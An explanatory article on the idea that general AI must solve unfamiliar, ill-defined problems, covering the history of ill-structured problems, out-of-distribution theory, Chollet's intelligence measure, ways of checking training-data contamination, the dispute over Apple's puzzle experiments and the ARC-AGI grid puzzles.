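# Solving unfamiliar, ill-defined problems as a test of general AI, and how forecasters date it

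## What the criterion says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle the whole range of intellectual work that people do, rather than a single kind of task such as chess or translation. Researchers disagree on how to recognise such a system. Some of them, and many outside commentators, hold to a demanding criterion. They say a general AI must be able to solve problems that differ from its training data in ways that matter for the solution, even when nobody has told it exactly what the goal is or given it a way to check the answer.

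The criterion requires problems to be unfamiliar, so that a system can't succeed just by adapting an existing solution, and ill-defined, so that it has to work out what needs solving. Suppose an island's only road runs along a sandbank that has begun to move, and the island council asks an AI system what to do. If the training data held several hundred consultants' reports on roads and moving sandbanks, the system could adapt one of them and serve the council well, but an observer would learn little about how it would cope with a difficulty that no consultant had written up. Now suppose the situation is new, but an engineer has already asked for the shortest road on a given map that stays three metres above high water and costs less than ten million pounds. A program can check the answer. The system may have to search hard for it, but the engineer did much of the work by deciding that the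 island needs a road at all, rather than a ferry or money for the families who would rather leave.

### What is unfamiliar to a language model

Whether a problem is unfamiliar to a system depends on what the system has already been exposed to. For a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that exposure comes from two main stages of training.

In pretraining, a developer collects an enormous body of text, cuts it into short pieces called tokens, and has a neural network predict each token from the ones before it. The network gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is almost zero when p is close to 1 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program slightly adjusts the network's billions of numerical settings,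 called weights, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The result is a model that continues text plausibly. Developers next train it to follow instructions, often using human ratings, and then apply reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model makes many attempts at a task whose result a program can mark, such as a calculation with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. If three attempts out of sixteen pass, the training program adjusts the weights so that the steps in those three become more likely and the steps in the other thirteen less likely. Someone has to supply the marking program, but not a written solution. RLVR therefore requires checkable tasks, which are tasks whose result a program can easily mark right or wrong.

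A system's training distribution is the range of examples and tasks it learned from, and how often each kind occurred. A problem is out of distribution when it differs from that range in a way that matters for solving it. Changing the apples in an addition problem to asteroids does not put it out of distribution. The label also applies only relative to a stated training set. The island's problem may be unfamiliar to one model but familiar to another whose developer bought the consultants' archive. Statisticians have formal accounts of such differences, but outsiders can seldom inspect a large commercial model's training data.

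### Problems that come with a test

The part of the criterion about ill-defined problems has a much older literature. The American computer scientist John McCarthy drew the basic distinction in 1952, in a paper published four years later as *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (McCarthy, 1956). It calls a problem well-defined if there is a test that can be applied to any proposed solution. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever.

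A Turing machine, an idealised computer, can carry out any such test, so McCarthy put every well-defined problem into one form. If f_m(n) is the output of machine number m on input n, the problem is to find an input g such that f_m(g) = r, given m and a desired output r. For example, if machine m is a proof checker that prints 1 for a valid proof of some conjecture, r is 1 and g is the proof.

One method solves every solvable problem of this kind, though it can never discover that a problem has no solution. It tries the possible inputs one after another, giving each a limited number of steps and returning later with a larger limit, so that one endless computation cannot block the rest. The method is hopelessly slow, and McCarthy likened it to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the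 1955 document that gave the field its name, contains the same definition of a well-defined problem and the same complaint about trying all the answers in order. McCarthy thought that blind search lacks any notion of partial success, and that a searcher that can tell when it is getting close has a great advantage.

RLVR has the same structure. The marking program serves as f_m, the model produces candidates, and training makes later candidates much better than blind guesses. So the line McCarthy drew in 1952 roughly separates the problems a model can practise directly under RLVR from those it can't.

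McCarthy noted that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined. His example was a problem with more or less satisfactory answers, where nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. In a 1982 commentary, he added that the approach had not seemed promising even when he wrote about it, because working backwards from the test makes no use of common sense or facts about the subject.

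### How people fill in what is missing

Walter Reitman, a psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, studied the problems without a test. Bell (2021), in *Two Musical Episodes at the Piano Keyboard*, describes how Reitman and the pianist Marta Sánchez recorded a composer who thought aloud over several days while writing a fugue. Near the start, the composer tried a rhythmic idea for a second melody to set against the main theme, but dropped it at once because it repeated the theme. The rule against repetition came from the composer's own earlier choices, not from the assignment, and Reitman called this process constraint proliferation. The assignment's one main constraint was that the product be a fugue, which Reitman called an open constraint because it leaves so much unspecified.

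Herbert Simon, who had built some of the first problem-solving programs with his colleague Allen Newell, wanted to know whether such problems were out of reach for programs of that sort. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, wrote "ill structured" where Reitman wrote "ill-defined", and most later authors treat the two terms as one. He listed six marks of a well structured problem, any of which a given problem may have to a greater or lesser degree:

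1. There is a definite test for a solution and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. Some problem space, meaning a set of possible states of the problem, contains the start, the goal and everything the solver might consider on the way.
3. The same space represents the moves from state to state, including moves the solver may think about but not make.
4. It can also represent anything the solver might learn about the problem.
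5. If the solver acts on the real world, the space reflects with complete accuracy what those actions will do.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

An architect designing a house starts with no definite criterion for judging the design. The possible materials include wood, reinforced concrete, camel hides and ice, and no list of them will be complete. The client names a budget, and the architect assumes the real figure is 1.5 or 2 times as high. Drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly. Simon observed that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though Wright presumably did not design them to.

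Architects still finish houses, and Simon's explanation of how they do it is the most influential idea in this literature. The word "house" reminds the architect of a floor plan and a structure. "Structure" brings to mind support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and "utilities" brings to mind plumbing, heating and wiring. Once the architect reaches the heating, the task is an ordinary engineering problem with a checkable answer, because the indoor temperature to maintain, the coldest weather to expect and the rate at which the walls lose heat can be recalled or found in a handbook. The whole task is "well structured in the small" but ill structured in the large. Chess is similar, because each move is a bounded calculation but the opponent's replies keep changing what the player has to solve. But with this method, decisions about the heating may spoil earlier decisions about the windows,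 and a requirement that nobody recalled may never enter the design.

Simon concluded that a machine for such work needs a problem solver that works on whatever well structured problem is in front of it, and a retrieval system that detects familiar features of the situation and brings in further constraints, subgoals and options. He saw no reason to expect that some undiscovered kind of mechanism was necessary. He also thought the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems was vague. He wrote that it was hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well structured problems, only ill structured ones that someone has formalised for a solver.

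One could reply to that last remark that the real problem solving happens during the formalising. Simon answered that, if so, only the first in a run of similar tasks would give anyone trouble, because the solver could reuse the formulation for the rest. But he granted that much of the effort does go into giving a problem its structure. That concession matters more than his answer when assessing an AI system, because a person who writes a precise specification for the system has already done that part of the work.

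Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, challenged Simon with data. Goel compared think-aloud records from three professional designers with records from two students solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. Overt deduction accounted for 41% of the statements in the puzzle records and 1.3% of those in the design records. The designers also decided for themselves when to stop and what counted as good, based on taste, professional practice and what they thought the client expected. Sometimes they tried to change the brief to suit something they already knew how to make. Unlike the rules of chess, a brief can be changed as part of the task, as when an architect talks a client into renovating the old house.

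With only five people, the comparison between experts and undergraduates provides little statistical evidence. A difference in behaviour also does not refute Simon, whose claim was about the underlying mechanisms. Goel's observation about standards is harder to dismiss. On an ill-defined problem, the solver supplies the measure of success as well as the solution, and may have to persuade someone else to accept both.

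### Wicked problems and the five missing parts

The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described the extreme case of ill-defined problems in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called social policy problems "wicked", meaning tricky or vicious, and gave ten reasons. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because each way of describing it already favours some remedy. Blaming poverty on poor schooling, for example, suggests better schools. It also has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Answers can be better or worse, but not true or false. No test of an answer is final, because its consequences continue for years, and each attempt changes the situation permanently, as building a motorway does. Every wicked problem is also essentially unique, because some detail peculiar to it may matter more than everything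 it shares with earlier cases.

The island's road is a wicked problem by this account. The fugue is ill-defined but not wicked, because the composer can discard a page without harming anyone. The criterion for general AI requires only ill-defined problems, so testing a system only on wicked ones sets a harder test than the criterion describes.

Between them these authors identify five parts of a problem that may be missing, and the island lacks all five:

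- **The start.** Nobody has established how fast the sandbank is moving, or how many residents want to stay.
- **The moves.** No list of permitted measures exists, and an adviser may add to it.
- **The goal.** "What should we do?" could mean keeping the community together, keeping it safe or spending as little as possible.
- **The test of success.** Two competent engineers could read the finished plan and disagree about whether it is any good.
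- **The stopping point.** Another month of surveys would always improve the plan a little.

Ill-defined problems are hardest for AI when there is no way to verify a solution. *Considering ill definedness of problem tasks under the aspect of solution space* sorts problems into five classes, from those with a single solution to those whose solutions nobody can verify. Problems in the fourth class allow a great variety of strategies, but anyone can still verify the result. Writing a program to pass a fixed set of tests often fits this class, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can still train a model to do it.

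### Passing one half and failing the other

The two halves of the criterion cross to give four kinds of task.

| | Well-defined | Ill-defined |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Find the shortest drive between two towns on a published map | Design a three-bedroom house for a flat suburban plot |
| **Unfamiliar** | Prove a conjecture that no one has proved, in a form a proof checker accepts | Advise the island council about its moving road |

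A system that proves the conjecture has done something no textbook contained, so it has passed the unfamiliar half of the criterion on that occasion. But mathematicians had stated the conjecture before the system began, and a checker could reject a thousand bad proofs without harm. The same system might hand the council a detailed plan for the wrong goal. Another system might cope with ill-defined problems when it designs pleasant suburban houses, filling every gap in the client's brief with what such clients usually want. It may still go badly wrong on the island, where the usual assumptions about roads and ground do not hold.

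A system might succeed in both of those cells and still fail in the bottom right one. Simon's account suggests why. His architect fills in the missing parts of the problem by recognising something familiar and recalling what goes with it, and Simon counted the house as ill structured only if the architect did not use a standard design. Familiarity therefore supplies structure, and when a problem is unfamiliar as well as ill-defined, the solver has to supply more of that structure with less in memory to draw on.

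For the same reason, the table's columns are less fixed than they look. Aleven, Ashley and colleagues (2006), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Intelligent Tutoring Systems for Ill-Defined Domains*, point out that well-defined fields often become ill-defined at their edges, where people are discovering new knowledge. A literature survey in the same volume cites Newell's 1969 question of why a field looks ill-defined to one solver and well-defined to another. Much of the answer must lie in what each solver already knows. Evaluators should therefore say for whom a task is ill-defined and relative to which training set it is unfamiliar.

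### Rival definitions, and what they do to a forecast

Three other definitions of general AI compete with this one. The first takes the abilities that psychologists measure in people, such as memory, reasoning, language and perception, and requires human-level scores on all of them. This shows where a system is weak. Those who prefer the two-part criterion object that test items usually come with a clear instruction and an answer key, so a system could do well on every item and still be unable to work out which abilities a situation calls for. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects instead that journalists who report AI systems' scores on IQ tests and college entrance exams ignore the differences between people and machines and mislead the public.

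Policy work most often uses the economic definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They chose this definition because it emphasises measurable task performance. Critics reply that much paid work is routine, so a system trained on enough records of that work might do most of it and still be helpless in the first week of a crisis unlike any on record. Such a system would still qualify as general under the economic definition.

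The third rival is efficiency in learning new skills, which the AI researcher François Chollet turned into a formal measure. It is the closest of the three to the criterion because it also discounts what a system has already practised. Unlike the criterion, though, it doesn't require problems to be ill-defined. A puzzle that tests quick learning normally has a right answer, which the person who set it knows.

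Chen borrows four standards for a good definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to what people already mean by the word, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The two-part criterion does well on similarity, since most people who imagine a general intelligence imagine something that can handle ill-defined problems it has not seen before. It does poorly on exactness, because both "unlike the training data" and "ill-defined" come in degrees. For the same reason, Chen warns against definitions that rely on words such as "broad" or "complex". Many forecasters therefore choose a target that is easier to date, such as the moment when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

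A timeline, the forecasters' word for a prediction of when something will happen, depends heavily on how that event is defined. A proper timeline is a spread of probabilities over years, which forecasters usually summarise with three dates. For example, a forecaster who gives a 10th percentile of 2029, a median of 2036 and a 90th percentile of 2075 sees a 10% chance that the event happens by 2029, a 50% chance that it happens by 2036, and a 10% chance that it happens after 2075 or never. Quoting only the median hides how unsure the forecaster is, and two people with the same median may disagree sharply about the next three years.

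Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts can change greatly with the question asked. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap is reasonable, because full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. But rewording the question while keeping the definition fixed could also shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years. The survey is three years old and the field has moved quickly since, so its dates are no guide to present opinion. The gap still shows why it matters to check that two timelines concern the same event before comparing them. Definitions do not account for all the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues also found that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

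### Would most people pass?

Many capable people would do badly on the task in the bottom right cell of the table. A good accountant or nurse might have nothing useful to tell the island council. If general intelligence is what people have, and many of them fail the criterion, the criterion seems to measure something rarer, such as inventiveness or long experience of public life.

Defenders can answer that the objection confuses the kind of problem with its difficulty. People often meet small problems that are both unfamiliar and ill-defined. A tenant abroad who doesn't speak the language comes home to find water running down the wall and a neighbour shouting through the door. A new employee hears that the last person left things in a mess and that it would be good to have them sorted out by the summer. Most adults can handle such situations even though nobody tells them the exact goal or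 the right answer.

Research on designers offers some support. Pirolli's *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (1992) reports on a project with Goel that studied architects, mechanical engineers and designers of training courses. Based on pilot studies, the team gave experts tasks that were "novel, but not beyond their expertise", such as designing an automated post office for a university campus. The experts worked alone with pencil and paper and took about two to four hours on each task. Because they were all professionals working in their own fields, the study provides little evidence about what an untrained person could do, but it does show that competent people can handle a new and open-ended assignment without being geniuses.

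The reply saves the criterion but makes it harder to apply. An examiner has to name the people who set the standard, then find tasks that are new to the AI system but within reach of what it knows, as the post office was for the architects. Such tasks are much harder to find for a model trained on a large part of everything ever written than for an architect. An examiner who keeps choosing stranger problems to make sure they are new will eventually choose ones that no human could solve either.

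## How to tell whether a problem lies outside the training data

A problem can be new to a model in at least four senses. Suppose a small model has been trained to perform two operations on strings of letters. One shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA.

A new instance is a string the model has never seen, such as MANGO, with an operation it knows. A new combination joins known operations in a way the model hasn't practised. For example, the model may have to move the first letter to the end twice, when in training it only ever did so once, before or after an alphabet shift. A new rule is an operation that did not appear in training, such as replacing each vowel with a number. A new domain changes the material, so the model has to apply what it learned to do with letters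 to a tune or a row of coloured tiles.

Real problems seldom fit into one category of newness. If an AI system advised the island council to combine a ferry timetable from one consultant's report with relocation grants from another, its plan would be a new combination. Building a road on the moving sandbank might require a principle that no report contains. People who argue about whether language models can handle new problems often mean different things by "new".

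### When the inputs change and when the answers do

Statisticians also distinguish a change in the inputs, x, from a change in how the correct answer, y, depends on them. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between inputs and answers, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose a model learned from summer photographs to tell whether the island's road is open. Winter photographs look different, but the same depth of water still closes the road. If the council buys taller buses, P(y|x) changes, because the road may now be open at a depth that used to close it. Training on more photographs with the old labels would then make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

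The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known limit on how much such changes can cost. Their result covers rules that sort inputs into two classes, such as open and closed. In the form that *UDALM* (2021) gives, it holds for every rule h in a set of candidate rules H:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the rule's error rates in the old domain S and the new domain T. The middle term is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in the old domain and how often they disagree in the new one. (Some papers, including *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), define d as the gap itself and drop the ½.) The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single rule in H makes across both domains.

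Suppose the model misjudges 5% of summer photographs. The pair of rules whose disagreement changes most between seasons disagrees on 2% of summer photographs and 30% of winter ones, a difference of 28 points. The best single rule has a combined error, λ, of 3% across the two seasons. The winter error is then at most 5 + 28 + 3 = 36%. The taller buses would increase λ. If no rule does well in both domains, λ is large, and *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) concludes that there is then no way to adapt from one to the other.

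The bound is little use for judging a language model, though it clarifies what can go wrong. It is only an upper limit on error, so a big gap between domains does not show that the model will fail. Nobody can work out λ without correct answers from the new domain. H would also have to include every rule the model's billions of weights can express. Some pair of those rules will agree on nearly all the old inputs and disagree on nearly all the new ones, which raises the limit to about 100% error.

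### In high dimensions, almost everything is outside

A more literal approach treats every training example as a point in space and asks whether a new problem lies among those points. A picture with 784 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The usual boundary is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when the new point lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside. Many researchers assumed that learning systems work well because they interpolate.

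*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that models can't owe their success to interpolation, which it defines as handling new points that fall inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region containing all of it. The paper starts with a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of N earlier points if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is smaller. For d = 100, the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 10^13 points. A picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 150,528 dimensions, for which the formula gives a threshold more than 22,000 digits long.

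The threshold is so high because a point is outside the training data if it lies farther out than every training point in even one direction, and a space with many dimensions has many directions. For example, a house may be ordinary in size, age and price but have more windows for its age than any house in the training data.

Photographs do not fill a ball evenly, but Balestriero and colleagues found that new points still tend to fall outside the hull in high dimensions when the data has more structure. In a simulation, they put all the data on a single bent line, and the number of training points needed for the hull to contain new ones still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the line bent through. They also tested a trained image network, which turns each picture into 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of those numbers, about 90% of ImageNet test pictures fell inside the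 hull of the training pictures. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Yet networks of this kind label ordinary test photographs well. The definition puts a new photograph of a cat outside the training data, along with every truly strange problem, so an examiner can't use it to tell them apart. It suits text even less, because averaging two sentences does not produce another sentence.

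How far a problem lies from the training data is more informative than whether it falls outside a boundary. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that all test images lie outside the hull, but finds that the models extrapolate only to a limited extent. An examiner with access to a language model's internals could record the numbers the model computes for a new problem and measure how far they are from those for the nearest training examples. This measure can still miss important differences. Two puzzles about crossing a river may have nearly identical representations because they share nearly every word, even if one has a solution and the other, with a slightly smaller boat, has none. The examiner could instead ask how much anyone would have to add to what the system already knows to get a rule that solves the problem.

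### Chollet's measure

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) considers how much must be added to a solution that fits the training data before it can solve a new problem. It uses the length of that addition to measure how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. Skill at a fixed task proves little, because developers can reach almost any level of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and the resulting system may be unable to do anything else.

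A task may also be new to the system but familiar to its developers. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. A puzzle could be new to the program, but its programmer had studied such puzzles and coded a method for solving them. Chollet therefore wants test tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before. The same problem would arise today if a company's staff studied a public test and commissioned ten thousand exercises in the same style. The real questions would still be new to the model, but people would have already worked out what the test requires.

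The formula for the intelligence of a system over a chosen range of tasks is:

I = average over tasks T of [ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C P_C · GD / (Priors + Experience)]

The value ω_T is how much the examiner cares about task T, and θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and P_C is its probability. Since the sum includes only successful curricula, a system that learns the task half the time gets roughly half the credit.

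The other three terms depend on H(s), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs s, and on H(s|b), the length of the shortest program that does so when it gets b for free:

- GD, the generalization difficulty, is H(solution | best training answer, starting system) / H(solution). The "best training answer" is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. GD is the share of the real solution that this program and the starting system leave unexplained. (Chollet's prose describes it as the share they explain, but the formula gives the remainder.)
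- Priors is the share of the solution that the starting system already contains.
- Experience is the relevant information that was new to the system at each step of training, added up and divided by H(solution).

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled False and 0.15 is labelled True. The shortest rule that fits is "x is greater than 0", but it fails when the next point, −0.1, is True. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled −0.1 correctly.

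Suppose the shortest adequate solution is 1,000 bits long. The starting system supplies 300 of those bits, so Priors is 0.3. Training supplies information worth 500 bits, so Experience is 0.5. If specifying the solution would still take 400 bits given both the starting system and the best training answer, GD is 0.4 and the ratio is 0.4/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.5. A slower learner that had to go over the same material until its Experience reached 0.9 would get 0.4/(0.3 + 0.9), or about 0.33.

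Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. The formula can still guide test design, and Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to follow it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, expresses doubt that efficiency in acquiring skills covers everything people mean by intelligence. The formula also gives a system a lower score for having more prior knowledge. That makes sense for comparing learners, but less for deciding whether a system with extensive knowledge can handle an unfamiliar problem, where GD matters most.

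### Four checks and how they fail

Examiners rely on rougher methods, the most obvious of which is keeping the test questions private. This stops developers from collecting the questions off the web, but an examiner who tests a commercial model usually has to send them to the company's computers. Secrecy also doesn't stop developers from producing similar questions once a few samples or a description of the format is public, and they can learn from repeated testing which version of a model does best.

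Another method is to use questions written after the model's training data ends. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) did this with clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* A 14-billion-weight model that fits on a single local machine answered 67% of about 530,000 older clues, and the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 answered 96% of a sample of 300. Both did almost as well on clues that appeared after their training. This is good evidence that the models hadn't just memorised the clues. But a new clue can be about an old fact, so the result shows only that they can handle new instances.

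It is also hard to tell whether mathematics competition problems lie outside the training data. The blogger Taylor Lunt, a sceptic about language models, argues in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) that olympiad problems need no deep thought from a system that has seen millions of broadly similar ones. Comparing results on older and newer questions can still expose memorisation. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that language models did worse on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. The older questions may have leaked into the training data, but the 2025 exam might also have been harder for models and not for people.

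Someone with access to the training data can search it for near-copies of the problem. A search for long runs of identical words misses paraphrases and translations. A search by meaning catches more of them but also returns thousands of texts that share only a topic with the problem. Outsiders can look for indirect signs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares results across benchmarks to detect scores that became inflated after a benchmark's release, but a real improvement in one subject could produce much the same pattern as leaked test questions.

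The remaining check is to alter a problem the model probably knows. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) asks for programs in obscure programming languages and compares the results with those in mainstream languages. If a model can sort a list in Python but not in an obscure language, it may have learned patterns specific to Python rather than how to sort. But obscure languages are often designed to be awkward, and they would slow down a skilled human programmer too. A drop in score is therefore hard to interpret unless the examiner knows how much harder the altered task is for someone new to both versions.

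### Models whose training data is known

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by training their own model on data they created. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did so in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using the two letter operations from the start of this section. Each exercise applied two operations in a row, and the training examples included the intermediate string as well as the answer. Written-out steps like these are called a chain of thought.

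On pairs of operations they had trained on, the models got both the working and the answer right 100% of the time. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, which was moving the first letter to the end twice. The score fell to 0.01%, because the models wrote the working correctly every time but then gave the wrong answer. Other models were trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the reverse order. Their working was wrong, but their answers were right every time because the order doesn't affect the result. When the test included an operation that was absent from training, the score was zero. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

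Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, but some of the zero scores are weak evidence for that. In those tests, the models had trained only on shifting each letter thirteen places through the alphabet twice. This returns every letter to where it began, so the correct answer in training was always the original string. Neither a model nor a person could have learned from that training what the other operation does.

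The failure on the fourth pair is more informative, because the models had seen both operations. Still, three pairs provide little evidence that a pair can be broken into parts, and the models quickly learned the fourth when it made up about 15 of every 100,000 training examples. The pattern held for models trained from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and for two existing models, of 8 and 14 billion weights, that the team trained further. All of them are much smaller than the leading commercial models, which also learn from far more varied material.

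Varied training data seems to help models solve unfamiliar problems. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) trained program-writing models in a setting where the distance between each test problem and the training set was known. With more varied training examples, first-attempt success on out-of-distribution problems rose from about 10% to about 19%. The right tools can also help. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), recurrent models, which carry a running summary from one token to the next, learned to use an external memory and then solved logic problems with 1,000 linked parts. They did less well on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs.

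Success in training can also hide complete failure elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge and the research programme MATS deliberately built a model that treated identical questions differently depending on which string of text came before them. Reinforcement learning on questions with one string cut the score on the same questions with the other string to zero. The researchers call the model an existence proof and say its failure may not resemble those that arise naturally.

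### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested commercial models whose training data they could not see. They used puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

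Models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi this began at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point the reasoning models reasoned less, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed the 31 moves for 5 disks almost perfectly, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect, but couldn't check, that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, familiarity with the puzzle mattered more than the number of moves.

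*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to the Apple team written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The Apple team had marked models as failing when they did not solve these impossible puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short to save space. When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

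In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases and noted that most models had already failed at three pairs. They also showed that running out of space was not the main problem, since with 8 disks the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255. The standard short program probably appears in the training data, so writing it out reveals little about reasoning.

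Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested both sides' claims with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that output length was not the constraint, and the model still struggled at about 8 disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, size was a poor guide to difficulty. The model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

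The dispute settles less about novelty than its fame suggests, because the Tower of Hanoi is one of the most familiar puzzles in computing. The experiments mainly tested whether a model can carry out a known method for hundreds of steps without a mistake. Even a tiny error rate can ruin such a task. A model that has a 99.99% chance of getting each token right, and never corrects itself, will produce a flawless 10,000-token answer only about 37% of the time.

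Later systems have solved much longer puzzles without collapsing, mostly by dividing up the work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, by handing out one move at a time and taking votes on each. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of n pieces in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The Apple team had seen models collapse on it at n = 4, or 24 moves. With the strategy in the prompt, and software that checked difficult moves by looking several steps ahead, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80% of runs at n = 17, or 323 moves.

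The weakness remained when GPT-5.2 had to produce each move in isolation at n = 15. It got certain moves wrong more than half the time, and voting couldn't correct errors that most of the votes shared. GPT-5.2 ran at a low reasoning setting and is no longer among the strongest models, so these figures don't show the limit of current models. Even so, they show that the collapse Apple reported in 2025 was not a fixed limit for language models.

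### What only the developer can know

Every method for judging whether a problem is novel depends on the training data, and for the leading models only the developer has it. *Beyond the Training Distribution* notes that even companies that publish a model's weights often keep its training data private, and Zhao and colleagues say this secrecy limits their own conclusions. A stated cutoff date is not enough, because it usually describes the web text used in pretraining, while the exercises used for reinforcement learning may be newer and may never have been public.

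An examiner could ask the company to search its training data for similar problems, but would have to reveal the secret question and trust a company that has an interest in the result. Even in an honest search, someone has to decide what counts as similar. If a model gives the island council an excellent plan, an outsider can't rule out that a contractor wrote training exercises about roads on moving sand. A poor plan doesn't show that the problem was unfamiliar, because it may simply have been too hard.

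## Unfamiliar problems whose answers can be checked

Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, so they look for problems whose solutions are unlikely to be in it. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from the ARC-AGI tests and research mathematics. The ARC-AGI puzzles were invented for the tests and are mostly unpublished. The mathematical evidence comes from conjectures that nobody had settled, so there was no finished solution to leak. A program can check a puzzle answer or a formal proof, so both sources mainly show whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems, rather than ill-defined ones.

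### Grids with a hidden rule

François Chollet published the first Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019, along with his measure of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs three versions of the test under the name ARC-AGI.

In versions 1 and 2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has to draw the result of applying that rule to a new grid. The rule might complete a pattern, make objects fall as if under gravity, or remove everything except the largest shape. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and a puzzle typically has two to six example pairs, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026).

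Suppose three examples each show several shapes in the first grid and only the largest in the second. The solver can test each rule it thinks of on the examples and drop those that fail. But if the largest shape is also the only red one every time, "keep the largest" and "keep the red one" fit equally well, and the solver has to judge which rule the author had in mind. A computer marks the solver's grid by comparing it with a stored answer, cell by cell.

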